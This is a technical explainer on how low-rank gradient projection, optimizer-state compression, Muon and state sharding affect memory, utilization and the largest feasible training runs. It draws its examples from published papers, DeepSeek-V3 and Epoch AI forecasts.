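PowerSGD approximates a layer's gradient with two thin matrices so that chips have less to send. GaLore, short for Gradient Low-Rank Projection, uses a similar approximation so that Adam has less to store. Take a layer whose gradient G is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is not larger than n. Training then goes as follows:

1. Every 200 steps or so, the chip computes the singular value decomposition of G, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The r strongest patterns give the columns of a projection matrix P, with m rows and r columns.
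2. At every step, the chip calculates R = PᵀG, a compressed gradient with r rows instead of m.
3. Adam updates its two averages from R and produces an update N, which is as small as R.
4. The chip multiplies N by P to get back to the full size, scales the result by a constant, and changes the parameters by that amount.

Each update moves the parameters only along the r directions in P, but these directions change with every refresh, so the parameters can move in any direction over a full run. LoRA, a common method for adapting finished models, is more restrictive because it freezes the original parameters and trains only a pair of thin matrices added to them. Zhao and colleagues prove that gradients approach a low rank during training in a simplified class of networks, which suggests, but does not guarantee, that restricting each update to r directions loses little in real networks. They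 found little difference between refresh intervals from 50 to 1,000 steps. Much longer intervals keep training in directions that no longer matter, and much shorter ones leave Adam with averages from outdated directions.

Adam's averages take 2mn numbers. With GaLore they take 2nr, and P takes another mr. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 1,024:

Adam: 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 33.6 million numbers

GaLore: 4,096 × 1,024 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 12.6 million numbers

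The optimizer state falls by 62.5 percent, or 75 percent not counting P. The total for the layer falls by only 31 percent, because the parameters and the full gradient still take up 33.6 million numbers. For a square matrix, the saving disappears once r reaches two-thirds of m.

GaLore adds little arithmetic. Projecting the gradient and projecting the update back take 4r FLOP per parameter, or about 4,100 at this rank. In the 7-billion-parameter test by Zhao and colleagues, each step covered about 131,000 tokens, for which the forward and backward passes take nearly 790,000 FLOP per parameter, so the projections add about half a percent.

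### GaLore's own tests

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. At 1 billion parameters and 13.1 billion tokens, GaLore reached a perplexity of 15.64, compared with 15.56 for ordinary Adam. At 7 billion parameters and 19.7 billion tokens, it reached 14.65, compared with 14.61 for a version of Adam that stores its averages in 8 bits. The 7-billion-parameter test was a single, untuned run of each method, and it was short, with fewer than 3 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. GaLore was slightly ahead in the first half of the run and slightly behind by the end, so it was unclear how it would do in a longer run.

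In the best-known results from these tests, GaLore with 8-bit storage cut optimizer-state memory by 65.5 percent compared with 8-bit Adam and by 82.5 percent compared with 16-bit Adam. The second figure is larger because 16-bit values take twice as much memory as 8-bit values. Total memory fell to 22 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

Projection accounts for only 9.6 GB of the 24.5 GB difference in total memory between GaLore and 8-bit Adam. Another 13.5 GB came from updating each layer as soon as its gradient was ready and then discarding the gradient. Other optimizers can also do this, but it does not work when a developer adds up full gradients over several small batches before each update, which is common when memory is short.

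The 8-bit version of GaLore processed tokens 17 percent more slowly than 8-bit Adam. A low rank can also increase the training compute needed. In a test, a 130-million-parameter model needed more steps at rank 128 than at rank 512 to reach the same loss. Zhao and colleagues present lowering the rank as a way to save memory by using more compute. In a forecast, the extra compute would appear as a compute-equivalent gain below 1.

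Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the longer test in *GaLore 2*, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 billion tokens with 256 H100 chips, once with GaLore at rank 1,024 and once with 8-bit Adam. GaLore's loss was higher than Adam's for the first 150 billion tokens, lower between about 200 and 380 billion, and level with it at the end. Average benchmark scores were also close, but the loss curves are stronger evidence because both models did no better than guessing on several of the tests.

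The run also needed a faster way to refresh P, because one ordinary decomposition for the whole model took up to 20 minutes. With about a million tokens per step and a refresh every 500 steps, the run needed some 950 refreshes. At 20 minutes each, these would have added 13 days. Su and colleagues switched to a randomized approximation that was 15 times as fast and just as accurate, which would cut the total to about 21 hours.

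### What the projection leaves out

GaLore splits the gradient into a part inside the chosen directions, PPᵀG, and a remainder, G − PPᵀG, which it discards. Chen and colleagues object that this loses information, especially at low ranks. In their experiments, adding the remainder to the update barely helped. Adam rescales the projected part using running averages, but it has none for the remainder, so the remainder gets a plain stochastic gradient descent update.

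Fira estimates the missing scale from the projected gradient. For each column of the matrix, it divides the length of the projected gradient after Adam's correction by its length before, and multiplies the same column of the remainder by that ratio. It also stops the corrected remainder from growing by more than 1 percent per step, because sudden jumps had caused spikes in the loss. For a model with 60 million parameters, leaving out the scaling raised perplexity from 31.06 to 37.06.

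Fira's optimizer state is almost as small as GaLore's, yet Chen and colleagues report better results than with ordinary full-rank training, which uses the whole gradient. At 1 billion parameters, Fira reached a perplexity of 14.31, against 15.56 for Adam. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness of Fira's updates helps training escape poor solutions, but a poorly tuned baseline could also explain the result. Fira also needs the full gradient at every update, which increases memory use when developers add up gradients over several batches, according to *Memory-Efficient LLM Training by Various-Grained Low-Rank Projection of Gradients* (2025).

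Pan and colleagues constructed a case in which GaLore fails altogether. They combined it with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two, on a small regression problem with a 20 × 20 matrix. Strong random noise affected 12 directions, the same number that GaLore was set to keep. Because the noise was much larger than the signal, GaLore kept the noisy directions and made no progress, while Muon without projection converged. The noise was deliberately extreme, so the example proves that GaLore can fail but doesn't show how often it does in language models.

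Their repair, GUM, makes the update correct on average. In each period, a layer takes full-size steps with a small probability q, using only the remainder divided by q. Otherwise it takes low-rank steps, using the projected part divided by 1 − q. The expected gradient is

(1 − q) × PPᵀG/(1 − q) + q × (G − PPᵀG)/q = G.

Only a few layers need a full-size average at any time, and using a lower rank in the others offsets the extra memory. Pan and colleagues pretrained models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters and averaged their scores on seven common-sense tests. GUM beat GaLore at every size. It also beat full Muon at the two smaller sizes, but at 350 million parameters it scored 37.4 against Muon's 38.2. These models are too small to tell whether the gap would widen at larger sizes. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) describes another way to get a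 nearly unbiased gradient, which is to draw the projection at random from a carefully chosen distribution.

### Comparisons with well-tuned full-rank training

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these methods independently in *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM*. They used the same kind of models and data as Zhao and colleagues and tuned each method's settings. They trained the full-rank baseline both with plain Adam and with Stable-SPAM, which periodically resets Adam's averages to zero and limits unusually large gradients. The table gives perplexity for three model sizes and the estimated memory for parameters and optimizer state at the largest size.

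| Method | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion | Memory at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank, plain Adam | 23.13 | 18.76 | 16.52 | 8.04 GB |
| Full rank, Stable-SPAM | 22.20 | 16.80 | 13.97 | 8.04 GB |
| Fira | 22.96 | 16.82 | 15.10 | 4.76 GB |
| GaLore | 25.31 | 19.37 | 15.57 | 4.76 GB |

At 1 billion parameters, both compressed methods did better than plain Adam but clearly worse than the better-trained baseline. Glentis and colleagues could not reproduce Fira's 14.31 because training diverged at the learning rate that Chen and colleagues recommend. The Glentis team had less compute for tuning at this size, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

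The exponent of −0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues can be used to convert these gaps roughly into compute. To match Stable-SPAM at 1 billion parameters, Fira would need about 1.8 times the training compute and GaLore about 2.2 times. The same calculation with the original GaLore results gives an increase of only 4 percent. The estimated extra compute therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers trained the baseline. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to GaLore, which might itself benefit from resets.

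Weak baselines affected other methods too. A plain low-rank model stores each layer's parameters as the product of two thin matrices. Zhao and colleagues reported a perplexity of 142.53 for such a model at 1 billion parameters, whereas Glentis and colleagues got 18.22, probably because their version did not start one of the matrices at zero. Glentis and colleagues lowered this to 15.01 by periodically resetting and rebalancing the two matrices, which beat both GaLore and Fira and used less memory. Low-rank models also need fewer FLOP per token because they have fewer parameters. However, full-rank and low-rank models improved at similar rates as FLOP increased, and Glentis and colleagues conclude that perplexity depends mainly on FLOP rather than on the structure of the model. Perplexity improved more slowly with FLOP under GaLore than under other optimizers for full-rank models, which would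 mean that GaLore's disadvantage grows with compute.

*Ori* (2026), which proposes another low-rank optimizer, still treats full-rank Adam as the practical upper bound on performance. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, says it is an open question whether low-rank structure is stable enough across model sizes, datasets and phases of training to justify replacing full-size optimizer states.

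### Shorter numbers and fewer statistics

Adafactor, which Shazeer and Stern introduced in 2018, compresses only Adam's average of squared gradients. Instead of storing the full matrix of these averages, it stores the total of each row and each column. To estimate an entry, it multiplies the totals for its row and column and divides by the sum of all entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The estimate is exact only if the rows are all multiples of one another. Adafactor can also drop the average of the gradients themselves, which leaves almost no optimizer state, but Zhao and colleagues kept that average in their tests to avoid a loss of performance. Keeping it makes the state about half the size of Adam's.

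Adam-mini gets a similar saving in a simpler way, by keeping a single average of squared gradients for each block of parameters.

8-bit Adam, which Dettmers and colleagues published in 2022, stores both averages for every parameter in 8 bits each. It divides them into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own block. The chip converts the numbers back to a longer format before each update. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the optimizer state takes about 14 GB, compared with 28 GB in 16 bits and 56 GB in 32. These savings multiply with those from projection, because projection reduces how many numbers are stored and 8-bit storage reduces the size of each.

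None of these methods is meant to increase how much the model learns from each token. At best they match Adam's loss, so the FLOP needed to reach a given performance stays the same.

### Sharding the state across chips

In plain data parallelism, every chip holds the same optimizer state. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues published in 2020, removes this duplication. Each of k chips stores the averages for one k-th of the parameters and updates only those. Halfway through an ordinary all-reduce, each chip has the complete gradient for its share of the parameters. With ZeRO, it uses that gradient to update its share, then passes on the new parameters instead of the gradient. The traffic stays at about 2N numbers per chip, and the result is the same as in ordinary training. More thorough versions also divide up the gradients and the parameters themselves, which adds some traffic.

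Sharding greatly reduces the memory per chip that compression can save. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Adam's averages take 560 GB in 32 bits. Spread over 1,024 chips, they take 0.55 GB per chip, so halving the optimizer state frees less than 0.3 GB of each chip's 80 GB.

GaLore does worse than this because the chips also need the projection matrix, which Su and colleagues describe copying to all of them. If each chip keeps a whole copy, then with k chips GaLore stores mr + 2nr/k numbers per chip for a layer, while sharded Adam stores 2mn/k. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 1,024, the two are equal at k = 6, and above that GaLore takes more memory. Su and colleagues measured the memory for an 8-billion-parameter model on two chips. GaLore needed 72.84 GB per chip, 6 percent less than the 77.64 GB needed by AdamW, a common variant of Adam with a state of the same size. The complete 16-bit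 Adam state of a 7-billion-parameter model, sharded across the 256 chips of their long run, would have taken 0.11 GB per chip.

A smaller optimizer state still helps developers who have few chips or who train over slow links. In the run that produced Covenant-72B, each participant had to hold a whole copy of the model on as few as eight chips. With eight chips, storing Adam's averages in 32 bits would take 72 GB on each chip. Sharding the state between participants would require them to exchange data at every step, which DiLoCo avoids.

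### Muon

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps only the running average of gradients. It transforms this average as a whole matrix, whereas Adam rescales each entry separately. The average has the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the different directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets all these strengths to 1, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones.

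Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon first scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeats a calculation that consists only of matrix multiplications:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

This changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 after one round, and a strength of 1 stays at 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes eight rounds with coefficients that quickly bring the strengths near 1, then two rounds with the coefficients above.

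The design stores one average instead of two, which halves the memory needed for averages. This saving applies only to the matrices inside the network. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that AdamW usually still handles the token embeddings, the output layer and parameters that do not form a matrix.

### Does Muon need less training compute?

Muon's proponents also claim that it reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. The evidence supports this, but estimates of the gain vary widely. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which Muon was up to twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) collects reported speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 3, and attributes part of the spread to the baselines used. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi reported a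 factor of 2, but they had given AdamW a notably low learning rate. In their mixture-of-experts comparison, they also stopped training before the learning rate had fully decayed, which may have favored Muon. In the original test, a contest to train a small model quickly, the speed-up was a factor of 1.3.

Results in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) fit the lower estimates. Muon halved the optimizer state and lowered the validation loss by 1.4 to 1.7 percent in models with 124, 350 and 760 million parameters. The lower loss corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3 to 1.4, using the scaling exponent from Kaplan and colleagues. Each step took about 15 percent longer, so the gain in training time would be closer to 1.2.

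*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared the two optimizers at a much larger scale, with up to 72 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss throughout, but the benchmark results were less consistent. On a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the same batch size, Muon scored 82.5 in mathematics against AdamW's 79.7, while the two were within about 0.5 points of each other on MMLU, coding and common sense. The difference was clearest with larger batches, which let a developer spread a run over more chips. AdamW's training deteriorated as batches grew, while Muon's remained stable up to 100 million tokens per step. The paper does not convert these results into a compute-equivalent gain.

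Whether Muon also saves time depends on how much arithmetic its matrix multiplications add. For a square layer with n rows, one round takes three multiplications of 2n³ FLOP each, so ten rounds add 60n FLOP per parameter. The model itself uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in the batch. With B tokens per step, the extra work is 10n/B times the model's own arithmetic, which is less than 0.2 percent for n = 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens. The share is higher in a mixture-of-experts model, because Muon has to process every expert while each token uses only a few. If all chips repeat the calculation for the same matrices, B is the number of tokens per chip. With 8,192 tokens per chip and the same n, the optimizer would do five times as much arithmetic as the model.

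This explains why measurements of Muon's overhead vary so much. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) used two language models and a reference version of Muon that took up more than half of the training time. Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on language when they were compared by time. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. *DMuon* (2026) describes software that removes the repeated work and overlaps the rest with training, and reports step times within 2 percent of AdamW's on average.

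SOAP, another recent optimizer, reduces the loss but uses more memory. It runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system fitted to each layer's gradients, so it has to store the matrices that define the rotation. In the test of a 760-million-parameter model, its optimizer state was 4.5 times as large as AdamW's and its steps took more than twice as long, but it reached a loss of 2.791, compared with 2.806 for Muon and 2.847 for AdamW. Khona and colleagues recommend a variant of SOAP over Muon wherever memory is not the limit. Measured in FLOP, this switch would count as algorithmic progress, even though it increases memory use.

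### What large training runs use

The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers used Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the rest, together with a modified form of ZeRO. Their stated reasons for choosing Muon were faster convergence and greater stability, not memory savings.

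Standard ZeRO cuts matrices into arbitrary slices, which works for Adam because it can update any slice on its own, but not for Muon, which needs the whole matrix. Khona and colleagues therefore assign complete matrices to different chips, balanced by size, and send out the updated parameters while the next forward pass runs. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large mixture-of-experts model, describes a similar scheme in which one chip handles each matrix. It also describes moving Muon's averages to the host computer's memory after every step and loading them back when needed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) documents a widely used training library that supports both sharding and this kind of offloading for Muon.

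The DeepSeek and Motif runs kept a full-size average for every matrix that Muon handled, so neither used low-rank projection there. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, and some may do things differently. On the public evidence, large runs deal with the memory problem mainly by spreading or moving the optimizer state, and Muon, the one new optimizer that has caught on, may also reach a lower loss with the same compute. A forecaster should count that lower loss as algorithmic progress and the halved optimizer state as a systems gain.

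## How saved bytes become higher utilization or larger training runs

Shrinking gradient messages and optimizer states does not change the arithmetic needed to train a model. It speeds up training only if communication or memory is the bottleneck, and only until something else limits speed.

### What limits a training step

In each training step, the chips do arithmetic, move numbers between their memory and their arithmetic units, and send data over the network. Good software does all three at once, so the slowest one determines how long the step takes. If the arithmetic takes 4 seconds, the memory traffic 3 and the network traffic 5, the step takes 5 seconds. Halving the network traffic shortens the step only to 4 seconds, because the arithmetic still takes that long.

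Memory traffic becomes the limit when each chip multiplies small matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work this out for Nvidia's H100. With 8-bit numbers, the chip can do 10¹⁵ multiplications and as many additions per second, but it can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its memory. To stay busy, it has to do about 299 multiplications for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes d³ multiplications and moves 3d² bytes, which is d/3 multiplications per byte. This ratio reaches 299 at about 896 rows. With half as many rows, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter, so the arithmetic units are idle half the time.

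Memory capacity is different because a run either fits or doesn't, but developers can usually make it fit by giving up something else. They can split the model over more chips, which adds communication, or process fewer tokens at once, which makes the matrices smaller. *Memory*, a guide to training on Nvidia's Hopper chips, describes the usual problem as fitting in a large run that is just barely too big without losing too much utilization. The benefit of freeing memory is therefore avoiding whatever developers would otherwise have given up to make the run fit.

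### Recomputing activations

Often they give up some arithmetic, recomputing activations instead of storing them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* estimates that one layer's activations take

sbh × (34 + 5as/h) bytes,

where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences processed at once, h the model's width and a its number of attention heads. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has a width of 12,288, 96 heads and 96 layers. A single sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 2.9 GB per layer, or about 275 GB in total.

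Under full recomputation, the chips store only the input to each layer, which takes 4.8 GB for the whole model. They recompute the other activations during the backward pass, so the hardware does 8ND FLOP, of which only 6ND count toward utilization. If the chips run at 48 percent of peak speed either way, utilization is 36 percent with recomputation and 48 percent without it. Freeing enough memory to avoid recomputation can therefore make training up to 8/6, or about 1.33, times as fast.

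The measured overhead can be slightly higher. In a test on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the forward and backward passes took 19.6 milliseconds, and full recomputation added 7.6 milliseconds, or 39 percent. The forward pass was more than a third of the total because the software overlapped some communication with the backward pass.

Developers can store some activations and recompute the rest. For GPT-3, the attention term 5as/h equals 80 and accounts for 70 percent of the activation memory, but recomputing it adds only 2.7 percent to the FLOP. An Nvidia team combined this selective recomputation with a way of spreading the remaining activations over several chips, and cut activation memory about fivefold. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100 chips, utilization rose from 42.1 to 54.2 percent, a factor of 1.29. Recomputation then added only about 2 percent to the time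 per layer, so freeing more memory to store activations could hardly have made training faster.

Gradient compression would not have helped much either. When the team went from one copy of this model on 280 chips to eight copies on 2,240, the all-reduce lengthened each step from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds. Compression could have saved at most 1.32 seconds per step, or about 3 percent, and the team expected to save almost as much by overlapping the all-reduce with the backward pass.

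Recomputation itself sometimes raises utilization. *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training* (2020) points out that recomputation frees memory, which lets a chip process more tokens at once, and the larger matrices keep the arithmetic units busier.

### Four ways to split the work

Data parallelism is one of four ways to spread a run over many chips. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips, which must combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different chips, each of which passes its activations to the next. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

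Pipelines can waste a lot of time. With eight stages, a batch that moves through in one piece keeps each stage idle for seven-eighths of the time. Developers therefore cut it into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share is

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m),

which is about 10 percent for 8 stages and 64 microbatches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time by postponing the part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for. It needs about twice as much memory, so here saved bytes can directly buy utilization.

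Large runs combine several methods. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Traffic grows with the degree of each method, while the number of chips is the product of the degrees, so combining methods needs less communication than using one method to a very high degree. Only data parallelism exchanges gradients of the parameters. The other methods mainly exchange activations and their gradients, which the compression methods for data parallelism do not shrink.

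### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developers published nearly everything needed to calculate its utilization. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters, and pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s.

Model arithmetic: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds

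Average speed per chip: 3.43 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US export rules, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* describes it as having the computing power of an H100 but less network bandwidth. Its 16-bit peak is therefore 989 trillion FLOP/s, which makes utilization 35 percent. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was 17 percent.

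Other reasonable assumptions give different utilization figures. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes attention and counts 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the 6ND rule. The higher count raises the two figures to 39 and 20 percent. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes a slower version of the H800 and gets 23 percent. The technical report describes servers of eight chips joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast internal connections, which suggests the faster version.

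*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) proposes a more exact denominator for runs that mix number formats. This denominator is the total FLOP divided by the time they would take if each ran at the peak speed for its own format. DeepSeek kept attention and the output layer in higher precision, and these made up roughly an eighth of the arithmetic, so the effective peak is about 1,760 trillion FLOP/s and utilization is about 22 percent. A forecaster comparing DeepSeek-V3 with other runs has to use the same convention for all of them.

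The restricted network was a serious problem for this model. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the computation itself, so doing the two in turn would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time. The developers dealt with this in several ways:

- Their schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so the chips can compute for one while they communicate for the other. It feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends and requires two copies of the parameters.
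- Each token goes to at most four servers. It crosses the slower InfiniBand network, at 50 GB/s, once per server, and NVLink then distributes it within the server at 160 GB/s.
- The chips send activations to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves that traffic compared with 16 bits.

The developers report hiding almost all of the communication between experts with these measures, but they had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15 percent, to manage the traffic. They ask chip makers to move this work to separate hardware.

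DeepSeek also used the memory it saved to reduce communication. It stored Adam's two averages in 16 bits instead of 32 without a visible loss of quality, kept many activations in 8 bits, and recomputed only some operations that need little compute. According to the report, careful use of memory let the developers avoid tensor parallelism, which would have added communication in every layer.

Gradients were a minor part of the traffic. At the full batch size of 63 million tokens, a step took about 20 seconds. Judging from how DeepSeek divided the model, each chip exchanged gradients for roughly 3.4 billion parameters per step. Exchanging them as 32-bit numbers over InfiniBand takes about half a second, so even perfect gradient compression would have made training only 2 or 3 percent faster.

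### The ceiling on utilization

Gains from higher utilization are limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent when it is measured against the correct peak speed. If algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given performance by a factor of three every year, then raising utilization by a factor of g is worth 12 × ln g / ln 3 months of that progress.

| Utilization before and after | Factor | Months of progress at 3× a year |
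|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 36% to 48%, by avoiding full recomputation | 1.33 | 3.1 |
| 21% to 50% | 2.38 | 9.5 |
| 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 10.0 |

The starting point of 21 percent is the *Beam Model Technical Report*'s figure for steady pretraining. Slow restarts after interruptions lowered Beam's average to 18 percent. Developers starting this low can still gain a lot, but they cannot reach 100 percent because chips cannot sustain their nominal peak and some of their capacity goes to communication. The highest figure in the Nvidia tests of recomputation was 56.3 percent, and rising to that level from 40 percent is worth less than four months.

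A gain in utilization also happens only once. A developer who goes from 40 to 50 percent gets 1.25 times as many FLOP from the same chips in every later run, but training compute doesn't grow any faster after that. To repeat that gain every year, the developer would have to go from 40 to 98 percent in four years, and utilization can't exceed 100 percent.

Developers may also have to work hard just to keep utilization constant as clusters grow. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer. They went from 384 to 12,288 processors with a scaling efficiency of around 90 percent, so 32 times the hardware trained the model about 29 times as fast.

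Better algorithms can also reduce utilization. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared several mixture-of-experts designs on 64 chips. For most of the run, a design with 5.6 billion active parameters needed fewer model FLOP than a larger one to reach a given loss. Dividing each run's FLOP by its utilization, which gives a quantity proportional to chip-hours, changed the comparison. For example, if a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3 but lowers utilization from 40 to 32 percent, the chip-hours needed to reach a given loss fall by only 4 percent.

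### How large a run can get

Saved bytes could matter much more if they raised the size of the largest feasible run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this limit in 2024. For a given amount of training compute, their model uses scaling rules to derive the number of parameters, batch size and number of layers. It then searches through ways of splitting the work to find the smallest cluster that finishes in three months.

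Larger runs get harder because the number of chips grows faster than the work in each step. A model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Doubling N quadruples the compute, so finishing in the same time takes four times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, the arithmetic in one step, which is 6N times the number of tokens in the batch, only doubles. Each chip then has half as much to do per step, and eventually its matrices become so small that moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

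Larger batches would give each chip more work, but their benefit is limited. A bigger batch makes the estimate of the gradient less noisy, which stops helping once the estimate is good enough. In a 2018 model by McCandlish and colleagues, a step with batch size B lowers the loss by

maximum reduction / (1 + B₀/B),

where B₀ is the critical batch size. At B = B₀ a step achieves half of the maximum reduction, and at twice that size two-thirds. Doubling the tokens thus buys only a third more progress. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute can use batches only about three times as large.

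For dense models on H100 chips, they find that utilization drops below their threshold of 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain when training runs exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, this happens at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs are possible but increasingly wasteful. When bandwidth is the limit, using ten times as many chips typically makes training only about five times faster, which doubles the cost per FLOP.

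The absolute barrier comes from latency, the delay before a chip can finish even a tiny operation or receive even a tiny message. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it in a few steps:

1. In a model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and one backward pass involve 4 × 120 = 480 operations that have to happen in order.
2. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips take part.
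3. Three months leave room for about 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters, which takes about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Latency is irrelevant for current runs, as the 20-second steps of DeepSeek-V3 show. Near the barrier, adding chips does not make training any faster.

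The model also shows how the next constraint becomes the limit once one is relaxed. The table gives the largest dense run that keeps utilization high under different hardware assumptions.

| H100 cluster | Limit in FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5 |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20 |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500 |
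| Unlimited network bandwidth and latency ten times lower | 9 × 10³¹ | 4,500 |

Combining faster links with lower latency raises the limit far more than one would expect from their separate effects. With both in place, even an infinitely fast network would less than double it.

### What low-communication training would change

Gradient compression does little to raise these limits. In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph solve by hand, the bandwidth limit comes from exchanging activations under tensor parallelism and from traffic within each chip's memory. Smaller optimizer states don't help either, because they already assume that very large clusters have more than enough memory and never need to recompute activations. This is consistent with memory being tight for DeepSeek-V3, which used only 2,048 chips, while a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 40 percent utilization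 would take about 6.4 million H100s.

DiLoCo relaxes a more important assumption, that all chips apply the same update at every step. If each of eight replicas handles a full batch between exchanges, the run processes eight times as many tokens in the same number of consecutive steps. The latency barrier grows with the square of the tokens per step, so it would rise 64-fold if the replicas learned as much from each token as ordinary training does, but they probably wouldn't. In the experiments of Charles and colleagues, eight replicas needed about 25 percent more compute at 2.4 billion parameters, and the largest models they tested had only 10 billion.

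DiLoCo also leaves the dependence between layers in place. Each replica still has to pass its tokens through every layer in order, forward and backward, and wait for its chips to exchange results along the way. Training on fewer tokens, using fewer layers or building faster hardware would reduce this delay, but exchanging gradients less often does not. (The model also ignores chip failures, which asynchronous versions of DiLoCo handle better than ordinary data parallelism.)

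The result depends most on how fast batches can grow. Epoch AI reports that the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ under a steeper rule that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. A still steeper rule from DeepSeek researchers raises it to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Actual runs suggest that their own rule is conservative. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, it gives a critical batch size of roughly 27 million tokens, less than half the 63 million that DeepSeek used. DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to keep its chips busy, so the comparison is not conclusive. Muon can train stably with 100 million tokens per step, which also suggests that the rule is conservative. An optimizer that saves memory might therefore raise the limit mainly by tolerating larger batches.

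### How close current runs are

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 40 times higher. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach the threshold 2.3 years after Grok 4's July 2025 release, in late 2027, and the latency barrier in early 2032. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, in which case these dates are too late.

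The assumed three months also looks short. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, a limit the trend reaches around 2027. In the simplified model, the largest run grows with the square of its duration. Extending it from three months to nine would therefore move the threshold to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the barrier to about 2 × 10³². The higher threshold matches the size of run that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecasts will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That forecast considered latency alongside electricity, chip production and data.

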